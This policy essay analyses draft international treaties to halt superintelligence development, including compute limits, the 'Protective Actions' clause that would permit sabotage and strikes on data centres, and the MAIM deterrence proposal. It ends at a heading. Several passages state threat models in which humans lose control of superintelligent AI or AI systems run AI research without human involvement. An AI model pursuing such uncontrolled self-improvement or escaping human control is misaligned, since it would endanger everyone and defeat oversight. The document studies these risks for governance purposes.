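# Enforcing international AI treaties by seizure, sabotage and force, and overseeing those who do it

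## What an AI treaty would have to enforce

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. No one has built it, though many AI companies say they aim to. Some researchers believe that humans could not control ASI and that it would probably kill everyone, and since 2025 a few of them have published draft treaties to prevent its development. Under these drafts, states would promise not to build ASI, let inspectors check their compliance, and have the right to act against anyone who tried to build it. As a last resort, they could use sabotage and military strikes.

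The September draft, published in 2025 on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would set up a governing council of 15 members. The November draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that argues for a halt. Its council would start with two members, the United States and China, and could admit others later. Both drafts call the council the Executive Council and place under it a technical body that serves as inspectorate and secretariat.

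### Why the drafts regulate chips and training runs

A treaty needs to forbid an act that inspectors can recognise, and building ASI is a poor candidate. The November draft defines ASI as any AI so superhuman that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", which no inspector can safely test for. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but they concede that nobody can confidently predict a new AI's abilities before training it.

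They therefore turn to computation, which can be counted. Training is the computation that sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and AI has advanced in recent years mainly because developers have used more computation for it. This has to happen on physical machines. MIRI's *Summary*, a short guide to the November draft, says that software is much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, but that the hardware passes through a few bottlenecks: NVIDIA designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines TSMC needs to make them. A frontier model takes thousands of these chips, which are expensive and use a lot of electricity, so a large data centre is hard to hide.

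Governments already exploit these bottlenecks for competitive reasons. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the best chip that China can buy under American licence is the H200, a second-tier NVIDIA chip, and on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to restrict the chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. In the same article, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was ordering few H200s because it was trying to build its own chip industry. He thinks it is "probably many years behind", but if China succeeds, it will be harder to police AI through chip supplies because inspectors will have a second supply chain to monitor.

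### The limits in the November draft

The draft relies on three units. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, and the size of a training run is measured by how many it uses. An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing speed equal to that of one NVIDIA H100, a common data-centre chip that can perform 989 trillion operations a second at the draft's standard 16-bit precision. A covered chip cluster is a group of AI chips with more computing capacity, or more memory, than 16 H100s. Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work together on the same job. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI likens them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab.

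States would have to move every covered chip cluster into a facility that the technical body monitors. The draft allows training runs below 10^22 FLOP without permission and bans those above 10^24 FLOP. For runs in between, a developer must report the run in advance, give the technical body supervised access to its code and data, and wait to begin until the American and Chinese inspectors at the site have both agreed in writing. A lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, which includes any further training of a model that existed before the treaty. The technical body can make exceptions for applications such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

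These limits are low. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times as much computation as the ceiling allows. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models, starting with GPT-4, with more than 10^25 FLOP, ten times the ceiling. The treaty would let people keep using such models but forbid anyone from training more like them.

The time 16 H100s would take to reach each limit shows how well the cluster rule protects the training rules. The times below are each limit divided by the chips' combined speed, assuming they run at half their rated speed.

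| Size of training run | Rule in the November draft | Time needed on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval | Up to 15 days |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report, approval and monitoring | 15 days to 4 years |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Ban | 5 months or more |
| Any training above 10^24 FLOP | Ban | 4 years or more |

Scher and colleagues argue that the cluster rule makes an illegally large training run on unmonitored hardware too slow to be feasible. This holds for the main ceiling but less well for post-training, where a violator with half a million dollars' worth of chips could break the limit in about five months without owning a covered cluster. Drafters could close this gap by lowering the cluster size that the rule covers, but it would then apply to many more universities and small firms.

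The limits also become outdated as algorithms improve. Better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year, and the size of cluster that inspectors must watch shrinks at the same rate. On that trend, work that needs 16 H100s would need fewer than two after two years and about a fifth of one, roughly a home computer, after four. This is why the November draft also restricts research into better algorithms and chips. In an emergency, it lets the head of the technical body change the thresholds immediately for thirty days, after which the Executive Council has to approve the change.

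Under one clause in the definitions, AI development that breaks the training limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". An enforcing state would therefore never have to prove the violator's intent. But a company that exceeded the limits through bad bookkeeping would be presumed to have the same aim as a government racing to build superintelligence, so a clause that permits force needs some other way to tell them apart.

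### Finding a violation and stopping it

Verification means finding out whether a state keeps the rules, and enforcement means making a violator stop. The November draft provides for verification through permanent inspectors at the monitored sites, protection for whistleblowers, and challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a suspected site at another state's request. States would also use their own satellites and signals collection, which arms controllers call national technical means.

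All of this helps against a state that cheats in secret, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it does not prevent open violations. If a government expels the inspectors and openly starts a huge training run, there is nothing left to verify, and the other states must decide how to respond. They may face the same decision over a country that never signed, since the drafters want the halt to cover the whole world. The drafters estimate that a deal between the United States and China alone would hold only until the next closest developer caught up, probably within a couple of years.

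The mildest coercive measure is sanctions, such as trade restrictions, frozen assets and visa bans. Next comes seizure of the violator's chips, then sabotage by cyberattack, and finally a military strike on the data centre. The drafts call such steps Protective Actions. (Under a rival proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, states would threaten sabotage with no treaty at all.)

The drafters want to go beyond sanctions partly because they believe a single failure would be final. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, survived when India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired the bomb. Scher and colleagues consider one ASI anywhere to be as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange, so they think an AI treaty could not allow even one such exception.

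The rest of the case concerns breakout time, the time a violator needs to reach a forbidden capability once it starts to cheat. A state with 10,000 H100s, again at half speed, would pass the 10^24 ceiling in under two and a half days. That is far short of ASI, and nobody knows how much longer ASI would take. The drafters fear that once AI systems can do AI research, they could produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. Sanctions, which work by wearing a government down, may take longer than that.

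Some of this urgency comes from the drafters' decision to let states keep their existing chips. They considered a stricter plan in which states would decommission those chips and the factories that make them. A violator might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would leave far more time for pressure short of force. The drafters chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using today's AI, and they are optimistic that good verification and the political will to enforce would be enough to stop a rogue state. A treaty that leaves more computing capacity in place needs faster and harsher remedies.

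Many people reject the premise. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote on 30 November 2026 that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports. He believes that developers can build AI safely and fears that a pause would let authoritarian states build it first, although he wants a legal speed limit on the use of AI to build more powerful AI. President Donald Trump has called the technology "almost completely good", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The heads of NVIDIA and Meta also want to press ahead at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. Researchers are divided too. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents put the chance of an extremely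 bad outcome at 10% or more if AI came to outperform humans at every task, so most put it lower.

These objections concern how dangerous ASI would be and whether a halt is wise, and don't address the point about timing. But if Amodei is right that a careful developer can build such systems safely, one violation would not necessarily cause extinction, and the argument for a quick strike is much weaker. The drafters answer that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt.

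### Where things stood in late 2026

No treaty of this kind exists, and Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for one was missing. The White House Accord of 29 September 2026, which Trump and the heads of several large technology companies signed, is voluntary, and The Brussels Times describes it as mainly self-regulation.

The United States and China have so far agreed only to talk. On 25 September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The name is misleading because Trump's administration uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind. The Chinese statement, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents alongside the American one, uses the term "AI". In both texts, the governments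 promise to exchange views on risks and benefits and to have a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither passage mentions a limit on training or chips.

The results of the November exchange are only partly clear. Bessent said in a speech, quoted directly in the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), that the two sides expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes. The Chinese account is much vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), citing the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi urged joint work to keep AI "under human control". VOA notes that the military understanding does not appear in any written statement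 from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. It is uncertain whether officials also held a formal session of the dialogue that month.

Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, reports that Trump said after Shenzhen that he and Xi wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not at the price of "trillions of dollars of value". In early December, The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported that they were expected to meet again within days, for the fourth time that year.

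MIRI's sketch of a route from the present to its treaty gives some idea of how far off the treaty is. Countries would first make joint declarations and track their own chips, then set up secure channels between senior officials, and only then negotiate verifiable limits. So far, the United States and China have an unwritten understanding and are still setting up an incident channel. Specialists in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the talks to produce a system for notifying each other of incidents, but no comprehensive governance of AI. One of them, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship will allow.

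Some legislators are more willing to support a ban. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills in the United States and the United Kingdom. The American bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently prohibit superintelligence. The government could break up companies that violated it and imprison their executives for decades, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders pushes plan to ward off AI ‘catastrophe for humanity’*. Sanders intends to reintroduce the bill when the new Congress meets in January. Penalties like these work only on developers within reach of the country's own police and courts. The draft treaties contemplate force for cases where a foreign government builds ASI itself or shelters a company that does.

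## What the draft treaties would authorise

In both drafts, Article XII, "Protective Actions", authorises the use of force. Its nine paragraphs are almost identical in the two texts, and the wording is meant to be provisional. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the commentary on the September draft, says that its writers are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law, and offers the text as an illustration. Some of the gaps in the article are probably oversights, but a government that copied it would copy them too.

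### The self-defence premise

In paragraph 1, the signatories recognise that the development of ASI anywhere on earth would threaten every party. They invoke Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves each state's right to defend itself, and say that self-defence may require "pre-emptive actions" because the threat would be so large and so fast.

Many international lawyers doubt that Article 51 stretches this far. But a state that signs can hardly argue, if another party later bombs its data centre, that an ASI project would have been its own business. It can still deny that it was building ASI. The premise also explains why Article XII doesn't require states to get permission for Protective Actions. The drafters treat these actions as self-defence, which is a right each state holds for itself.

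### The evidence and the violation

Paragraph 2 allows a state party to take Protective Actions where there is "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is conducting, or "imminently intends to conduct", activities aimed at developing or deploying ASI. These activities must also violate one of six articles, which cover the ban on ASI, the training limits, the duty to move chips into declared sites, the tracking of new chips, the monitoring of chip use, and the ban on certain AI research. The response must be "necessary and proportionate".

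A single state can do all this, including bombing a building, without any other government's agreement. It judges for itself whether its evidence is credible, and it need not show the evidence to the Executive Council or the target before it acts. Article X sets nearly the same standard for a challenge inspection, "credible information", but the Council must approve the inspection, so a state needs other governments' agreement to send inspectors in.

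The "other actor" may be a company, so foreign forces could attack a firm in a country whose government had kept every rule. Paragraph 2 does not expressly require them to ask that government to close the firm down first. One could argue that an attack is never necessary until they have asked, but a careful drafter would make the requirement explicit.

The aim may be difficult to prove in some cases, because the presumption that unauthorised development aims at ASI applies only to breaches of the training limits. If intelligence officers find a warehouse full of undeclared chips, the acting state still needs some evidence of what the owner wanted them for.

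The conditions for using force can also change, because Article XII applies to the current training limits, which the head of the technical body can tighten overnight. A training run that was legal one day could therefore be grounds for force the next. A short grace period would solve this by letting the developer stop the run before anyone acted on the new limit.

Oddly, the six articles do not include Article X, on inspections. A state that refused to admit inspectors would break the treaty, but this alone would not meet the test in paragraph 2. Yet one of the precedents that Scher and colleagues cite for Article XII is Operation Desert Fox, the bombing of Iraq in 1998, which followed Iraq's failure to comply with UN inspections. Other governments would probably treat a refusal as evidence that the state was hiding prohibited activity, and the drafters should decide how much weight that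 evidence deserves.

Paragraph 2 also applies to non-parties, although a state cannot violate a treaty it never joined. "Violation" must therefore mean an act that would break the rules if the state were a party. Under Article I of the September draft, only parties may own or operate AI chips that could lead to ASI if nobody supervised them, so a non-party with a large commercial data centre may already be doing something that the treaty forbids. An attacker would still need evidence that the data centre was working towards ASI. But the non-party could not use the treaty's dispute procedure to contest the accusation, since only parties can raise a concern.

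### Last resort, except in emergencies

Under the September draft, Protective Actions "should be used as a last resort". The draft mostly uses "shall" for duties, so "should" reads more like advice. The next sentence is firmer and requires states to try other approaches first, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council, but it doesn't specify how many or for how long. An appeal to the Security Council seems to count even if the Council doesn't answer.

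This duty does not apply in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", which the article does not define. Paragraph 1 rests on the speed of the threat, so a government that accepts it will regard almost any real ASI project as time-sensitive. The same government also decides whether the exception applies.

Scher and colleagues write in their commentary that military action should always be a last resort, "after all other diplomacy has failed", but the clause itself is less strict. Drafters who want that rule would have to write it into the article, for example by limiting the exception to cases where the violator would reach a specified level of capability before the Council could meet.

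The list of earlier steps also omits the treaty's own dispute procedure. Under Article XI, a party that suspects another can demand an explanation. The suspect must acknowledge the demand within 36 hours and provide the explanation within five days. The accuser can then ask the Council for a challenge inspection, and the suspect must open the site within 24 hours of the Council's call. Article I of the September draft presents this procedure as a way to minimise unnecessary Protective Actions, but Article XII does not require anyone to use it. The drafters hope it is fast enough that states will wait for the result, but concede that no treaty can stop a state from acting sooner if it thinks its security is at stake.

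If the suspect uses all the time it is allowed, the procedure takes about six days, plus however long the Council deliberates. In six days, roughly 4,000 H100s at half their rated speed would pass the main training limit of 10^24 FLOP, so a bigger data centre could break it before inspectors arrived. But that limit is far short of ASI, and if getting from there to ASI takes months, a six-day wait matters little. There is a good case for making the procedure compulsory when the suspect is a party, and letting a state skip it only if it can show that it has less time than that.

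### The four measures

Paragraph 3 gives four examples of Protective Actions:

- cyber operations to sabotage AI development
- interdiction or seizure of covered chip clusters
- military action to disable or destroy AI hardware
- physical disablement of facilities or assets that directly enable AI development

The idea predates both texts. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025), a talk published that August, discussed sanctions and destroying infrastructure as possible responses to a violator. Sanctions later became one of the steps that come before a Protective Action.

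The words "such as" leave the list open, and the article does not rank the measures. Only the general test of necessity obliges a state to try seizure before an air strike. The same last-resort rule applies to all four measures, although a cyber operation that delays a training run by a week does far less harm than a bombing. A graded clause could permit the milder measures earlier and allow strikes only after those had failed.

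The targets are also broad. In the September draft, AI hardware includes networking equipment, power supplies and cooling. A power supply might be a unit in a server rack or, on a broad reading, a substation that also serves a town. "Facilities or assets" is even vaguer. It could include a chip factory, and without the word "directly", it would cover most of the electricity grid.

The article neither names people as targets nor excludes them. This matters because banned research can trigger action under the article. A few researchers developing a new training method on ordinary computers may have no hardware worth destroying, and a government determined to stop them might decide that the relevant "assets" are the researchers. Adding a sentence that excludes people as targets could rule out that interpretation.

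### Harm to civilians, and pretexts

Under paragraph 4, states must minimise collateral harm, including harm to civilians and essential services, "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". Both qualifications favour the attacker. A state could reject the safest way to hit a data centre if another way was more likely to destroy it. The paragraph also sets no level of civilian harm at which a state must call off the attack.

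Proportionality, which weighs the harm an action does against the harm it prevents, would not provide that ceiling, because under paragraph 1 the life of all people is at stake and almost no civilian death toll outweighs that. Most of the restraint therefore has to come from necessity, meaning whether something less destructive would have stopped the project. The ordinary law of war would still apply to an armed strike, and it forbids attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm for the military advantage expected. The drafters could cite it in paragraph 4 and delete the two qualifications.

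Paragraph 5 limits Protective Actions to preventing ASI. States may not use them as a pretext for taking territory, changing a regime, extracting resources or pursuing broader military objectives. The paragraph bans only "permanent" occupation, so troops could apparently hold a site for months while someone removed the chips. Pretexts are also hard to prove. A government may sincerely want to stop an ASI project and also be glad to weaken a rival, and the paragraph does not address mixed motives.

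### The public statement and the end of an action

Paragraph 6 requires a public Protective Action Statement "at initiation or as soon as security permits". The acting state must explain its protective purpose, identify the activities and assets it is targeting, set out the conditions under which it will stop, and commit to stopping once they are met. Other governments can then hold the state to its own conditions. But the state does not have to publish its evidence, which everyone else would most want to see. It also decides when security permits a statement, so it might never publish one after a covert sabotage operation.

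An action must end as soon as any one of three things happens: the treaty's organisation certifies that the activities have ceased, the target verifiably gives up or destroys its chips, or the acting state decides for itself that the threat has abated. The wording of the last two is mostly clear, though someone has to verify what happened to the chips. The first is less clear, because the certificate comes from the International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA), which the treaty would create, in the September draft and from "the coalition" in the November draft. Each has both a Council and a technical body, and neither draft specifies in this paragraph which of them issues the certificate. Paragraph 5 has a similar rule. In one copy of the September draft, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Article XII*, the body that must verify the end of the threat is "AIAI", evidently a mistake for ISIA,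 which is the name in the annotated copy.

The action has no time limit. Inspectors may be unable to enter a site under attack, and they can hardly certify a site they cannot enter. In that case the action can go on until the state that began it is satisfied. A fixed term, after which the Council would have to renew the action, would put the burden of justifying further action on the attacker.

### The promise not to retaliate

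Paragraph 8 places the heaviest obligation on signatories. Parties promise not to regard "measured" Protective Actions as provocative acts and not to answer them with reprisals or sanctions. They also agree that an action meeting the article's requirements is neither aggression nor a justification for using force in return. Lawyers might call this advance consent, since a state agrees by treaty to coercive measures that others may later take against it. The promise also binds any of the target's allies that are parties, so a government would in effect be agreeing not to defend an ally against such actions.

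All of this depends on the action being measured and within the rules, but nobody is responsible for deciding that at the time of the attack. The Council reviews each action under paragraph 9 only afterwards. Until then, the government whose data centre was attacked will judge for itself, and it will be tempted to conclude that the attack was excessive and that its promise therefore does not apply. The promise may help most where the target half expects the attack and wants an excuse not to escalate. States outside the treaty make no such promise, and they and their allies may treat a strike as an act of war.

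If the Council finds that an action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can respond only with the measures in Article XI. Those measures are better suited to a state that has broken the AI rules than to one that has attacked the wrong target.

### The Council's recommendation

The second route to a Protective Action begins when the Council determines that a party has violated the treaty. The Council can then require more monitoring or restrictions, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend that parties take Protective Actions under Article XII.

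The recommendation does not oblige any state to act, and states can act without it. It mainly gives political cover to a government that attacks, which can then point to a finding that others made beforehand. That makes it harder for the target to claim that the attack was a pretext. The Council can use this route only against parties to the treaty, but it can respond to violations that paragraph 2 leaves out, such as a refusal to admit inspectors. It can only recommend actions "under Article XII", so the conditions there presumably still apply, including the need for credible evidence of an ASI project.

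The draft AI treaties borrow their council's enforcement power from the Chemical Weapons Convention. According to their commentary, the Convention's Executive Council can recommend remedies, including sanctions. Under the Convention itself, however, the conference of all member states recommends collective measures, which must conform with international law. The AI drafts thus give a small council a power that the Convention reserves for the whole membership, and they extend it to air strikes. The Convention also provides for taking grave cases to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. In the AI drafts, that step appears only in the commentary.

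### The two drafts side by side

| Matter (paragraph of Article XII) | September draft | November draft |
|---|---|---|
| Premise (1) | ASI anywhere threatens all parties, and self-defence may require pre-emption | Same |
| Who may act (2) | Any single party, without prior approval | Same |
| Possible targets (2) | Any state or other actor, party or not | Same |
| Earlier steps (2) | "Shall" come first, except in emergencies | Come first, with the same exception |
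| Measures (3) | Cyber sabotage, seizure, military action, physical disablement | Same |
| Collateral harm (4) | Parties "shall minimize" it wherever practical | Parties "minimize" it wherever practical |
| Public statement (6) | At the start or as soon as security permits | Same |
| Who confirms that the threat is over (5, 7) | The ISIA, or the acting state | The coalition, or the acting state |
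| Retaliation (8) | Parties "shall not" retaliate against measured actions | Parties "do not" retaliate against measured actions |
| Review (9) | Council of 15 reviews and reports to the Conference of the Parties | Council that begins as the United States and China reviews, with no report to a conference |
| Recommendation by the Council (Article XI) | Available, not required | Same |

The two drafts differ most in how a Protective Action would be reviewed. The September draft provides for a report to the Conference of the Parties, which includes every member, each with one vote, and meets at least once a year. The report would let states without a seat on the Council see whether the Council had excused an unjustified attack. The November draft omits the report, so the first reviewers would be the two governments most capable of carrying out a Protective Action. Paragraph 9 would not oblige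 them to tell anyone else what they found.

Treaty writers normally use "shall" for a binding duty. The November wording drops it, perhaps only for style, but a state that had just retaliated could argue that "do not undertake reprisals" describes how parties usually behave and creates no obligation. A final text should restore "shall", especially in paragraphs 4 and 8.

### Two proposals that stop short of force

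An AI treaty can have the same training limit without any of this. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted a ban on AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling that the later drafts also chose. Several of its articles deal with enforcement:

- Under Article II, governments report anyone they suspect of building highly dangerous AI to the UN Security Council, and investigate credible threats.
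- Under Article IV, each state prepares and regularly tests an emergency plan for halting dangerous development, for example by stopping a training run as it reaches the limit or withdrawing access to a model.
- Under Article V, each state takes "appropriate measures" to enforce the treaty and reports where its large concentrations of chips are.
- Under Article VI, the parties negotiate in good faith to create an international agency that would verify compliance.
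- Under Article XII, which happens to share its number with the clause on Protective Actions, they settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means.

None of these articles authorises an attack on another state. The emergency plans come closest, because Miotti does not expressly confine them to a state's own territory, but his examples are things a government does at home. The Security Council could still order force under the UN Charter, unless one of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, vetoed it. States would also keep whatever right of self-defence they already have, but the target would not have promised not to retaliate.

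The second proposal is the Conditional AI Safety Treaty of Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. It is a list of recommended provisions, not a finished treaty text. Developers could train models above a compute threshold as long as AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, were convinced the risk was acceptable. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, the states parties would have to make sure the developer paused. According to the abstract, the institutes would have the authority to pause development, but the provisions leave "ultimate responsibility" for enforcement with governments. Scholefield and colleagues also suggest that an international institution should carry out inspections, partly to reduce the potential for conflict between states.

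This treaty does not authorise force, and it contains no penalty for a government that refuses to pause its own project. That suits this treaty better than it would suit MIRI's, because this one assumes that supervised developers can sometimes work safely above the threshold. Scholefield and colleagues put more hope in incentives, especially trade and a share in the benefits of AI. They describe a scheme by Robert Trager and others in which an international organisation would certify countries that met its safety standards, and certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with the rest. An uncertified country could keep its data centres but would lose customers for their products.

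## Whether to write the power into the treaty

Article XII is only one way to deal with force. A treaty could instead omit the subject, as Miotti's compute-cap treaty does, which would leave each state with whatever right to use force it already has. Or governments could do without a treaty and threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects.

Deleting the article that authorizes force would not prevent its use. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no clause that lets its members attack a nuclear site, yet Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. Without the article, though, the treaty would have no rules for such an attack. Its members would not have promised to try sanctions first, explain the attack in public, stop when the threat ends or refrain from retaliating.

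### The case for saying it openly

The best-known call for force came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a March 2023 essay for *Time* magazine, he proposed an international moratorium on large training runs and wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He meant a datacenter in a country outside the agreement, and he thought people should fear a breach of the moratorium more than a shooting conflict between nations. Many readers remembered only the airstrike. In a later addendum, he defended his bluntness, arguing that anyone who wants an effective treaty should admit that enforcing it may mean sanctions that starve families, or a war.

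Scher and colleagues argue for an explicit clause on more practical grounds. Governments have a clearer incentive to comply if they know in advance what others may do to a violator. A treaty also has to address force explicitly to limit its misuse, for example by banning its use under a pretext.

Both reasons are sound up to a point. But a clause only permits other states to attack a violator, and a government that doubts they would do so will still doubt it. How useful the limits are depends on their wording.

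Scher and colleagues also admit that similar agreements usually leave the use of force implicit. Diplomats probably have good reasons for this, since a legislature that ratified Article XII would be agreeing that foreign governments may lawfully bomb buildings in its own country. Leaving it implicit also lets states that disagree about the law of self-defence sign the same text.

Leaving the use of force out of the treaty would cause problems in a crisis. The research institute RAND has run exercises on how the US government should respond to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across a wide range of tasks. According to *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants who thought AGI would favour whoever moved first wanted a more aggressive response, which the government could have carried out only by bypassing its usual procedures. Officials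 who thought this way would be making up rules for an attack when they were least willing to accept any. A treaty could set the rules beforehand, although the same officials would decide whether to invoke its emergency exception.

### How mutual threats would work

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is the option without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) named it after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

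Their argument starts with a state whose rival is close to building superintelligence. If the rival loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger. If it keeps control, it may gain weapons that overwhelm other states and perhaps even disable their nuclear deterrents. The state has reason to fear the rival's project either way, so a promise of peaceful intentions would not reassure it.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the most likely route to such a lead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. They imagine a developer running 10,000 copies of an AI that works 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Even if this made research only ten times faster overall, the developer would make a decade of progress in a year.

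They also argue that sabotage is fairly easy. Frontier projects need enormous data centres, and nobody can currently defend an above-ground one against hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal staff could still sabotage it. A government that understands this will expect its rivals to wreck its project before completion, so it should hold back.

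The threats form a ladder:

- espionage, to find out what the rival is building
- covert sabotage, which makes the project fail or disappoint
- open cyberattacks that visibly disrupt it
- missile or bomb attacks on data centres, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider probably unnecessary
- wider hostilities, or threats against things that have nothing to do with AI

States have to maintain this kind of deterrence. Each side must know the escalation ladder and that the other is ready to climb it, or it may mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. Governments must keep large stocks of chips away from reckless regimes, because the threat works only on rational ones. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to put data centres far from cities, let rivals see some of what happens inside them, and agree not to fortify them. They model that agreement on the Anti-Ballistic Missile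 Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their own missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

Several of these conditions are agreements between rivals, so MAIM is less of an alternative to a treaty than it first appears. Hendrycks and colleagues scorn a voluntary pause, but on enforcement they sound much like the drafters at MIRI: "Without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged". The two groups disagree mostly about what has to come first.

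### What the defence of MAIM added

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja set MAIM a more modest goal in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025). It has to hold off the most destabilising projects for some years, until states can move to a system they can verify, but it need not prevent superintelligence for ever. The minimal version needs no new treaty, but they say that the more stable versions include verification and enforcement.

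They also distinguish MAIM more sharply from nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power deters by promising to retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM a state acts before its rival finishes, as the United States has done against Iran's nuclear programme, so it doesn't matter whether anyone could retaliate afterwards. They argue that it also doesn't matter whether the victim can tell who sabotaged it, since a developer who expects sabotage from somewhere has enough reason to hold back.

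This last point fits badly with the rest of their case. Hendrycks and Khoja want the early rungs of the ladder to signal that a line has been crossed. But training runs can also fail for innocent reasons. Hendrycks and colleagues count this as useful cover for a saboteur, yet a developer who blames a software bug has not received the signal. An attacker therefore has to choose between hiding the sabotage and using it as a warning. Article XII tends to favour warning, because it requires a public statement.

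The RAND political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues objected that threats to sabotage a rival's AI are "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this confuses self-defence with aggression. They argue that the state that seeks total dominance through ASI is the aggressor, and that other states could regard its project as an act of war. Paragraph 1 of Article XII has a similar premise, but the target has usually signed the treaty that contains it. Under MAIM the attacker asserts the premise without the target's agreement, and a target that believes its project is peaceful will see an unprovoked attack.

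### What a rival can see

Sabotage can deter dangerous projects only if states can tell which projects are dangerous. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, makes the fullest case for doubting that they can. Chips, computing capacity and data centres are easiest to watch, but progress also comes from better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data, which are much harder to see. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials said they were surprised by what it had achieved with comparatively little hardware.

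A state can therefore act on a false alarm or miss a real threat. American analysts might see China stockpile chips for a national cloud-computing service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence and recommend sabotage. Or they might fail to notice a new kind of model and do nothing until China had won. Missing a real threat looks fatal, so a frightened government will prefer to risk acting on a false alarm. Its rival knows this and so has a reason to strike first. AI Frontiers calls the result a deeply unstable system.

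Spying could make the race faster. An agent who can report how far a rival's laboratory has got can often also report how it did so, and AI Frontiers points out that each side could use what it learned to speed up its own project. Governments would respond with more secrecy and false reports of slow progress, and their rivals would then know even less.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but say that any race to ASI carries these dangers and that MAIM does not create them. They are partly right, since American and Chinese spies will misread each other's AI projects whether or not anyone has published a doctrine. But Hendrycks and colleagues also advise governments to expand their means of sabotage and make their readiness to use them common knowledge. Unless intelligence also improves, that advice makes mistaken attacks more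 likely.

A treaty with inspectors does better here because they can examine declared sites directly, leaving guesswork only about undeclared ones. It would also reduce the problem of dispersal, which is that an attack on one data centre would leave the others running. AI Frontiers counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, some spread over several sites, and more in allied countries. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI-assisted verification to deal with dispersed projects in the far future, but AI Frontiers objects that the tools do not exist and may come too late. A state that moved its chips into monitored facilities, as the November draft requires, would become easier to inspect but also easier to attack, which is a lot to ask of it without written limits on the attack.

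### Where the red line is

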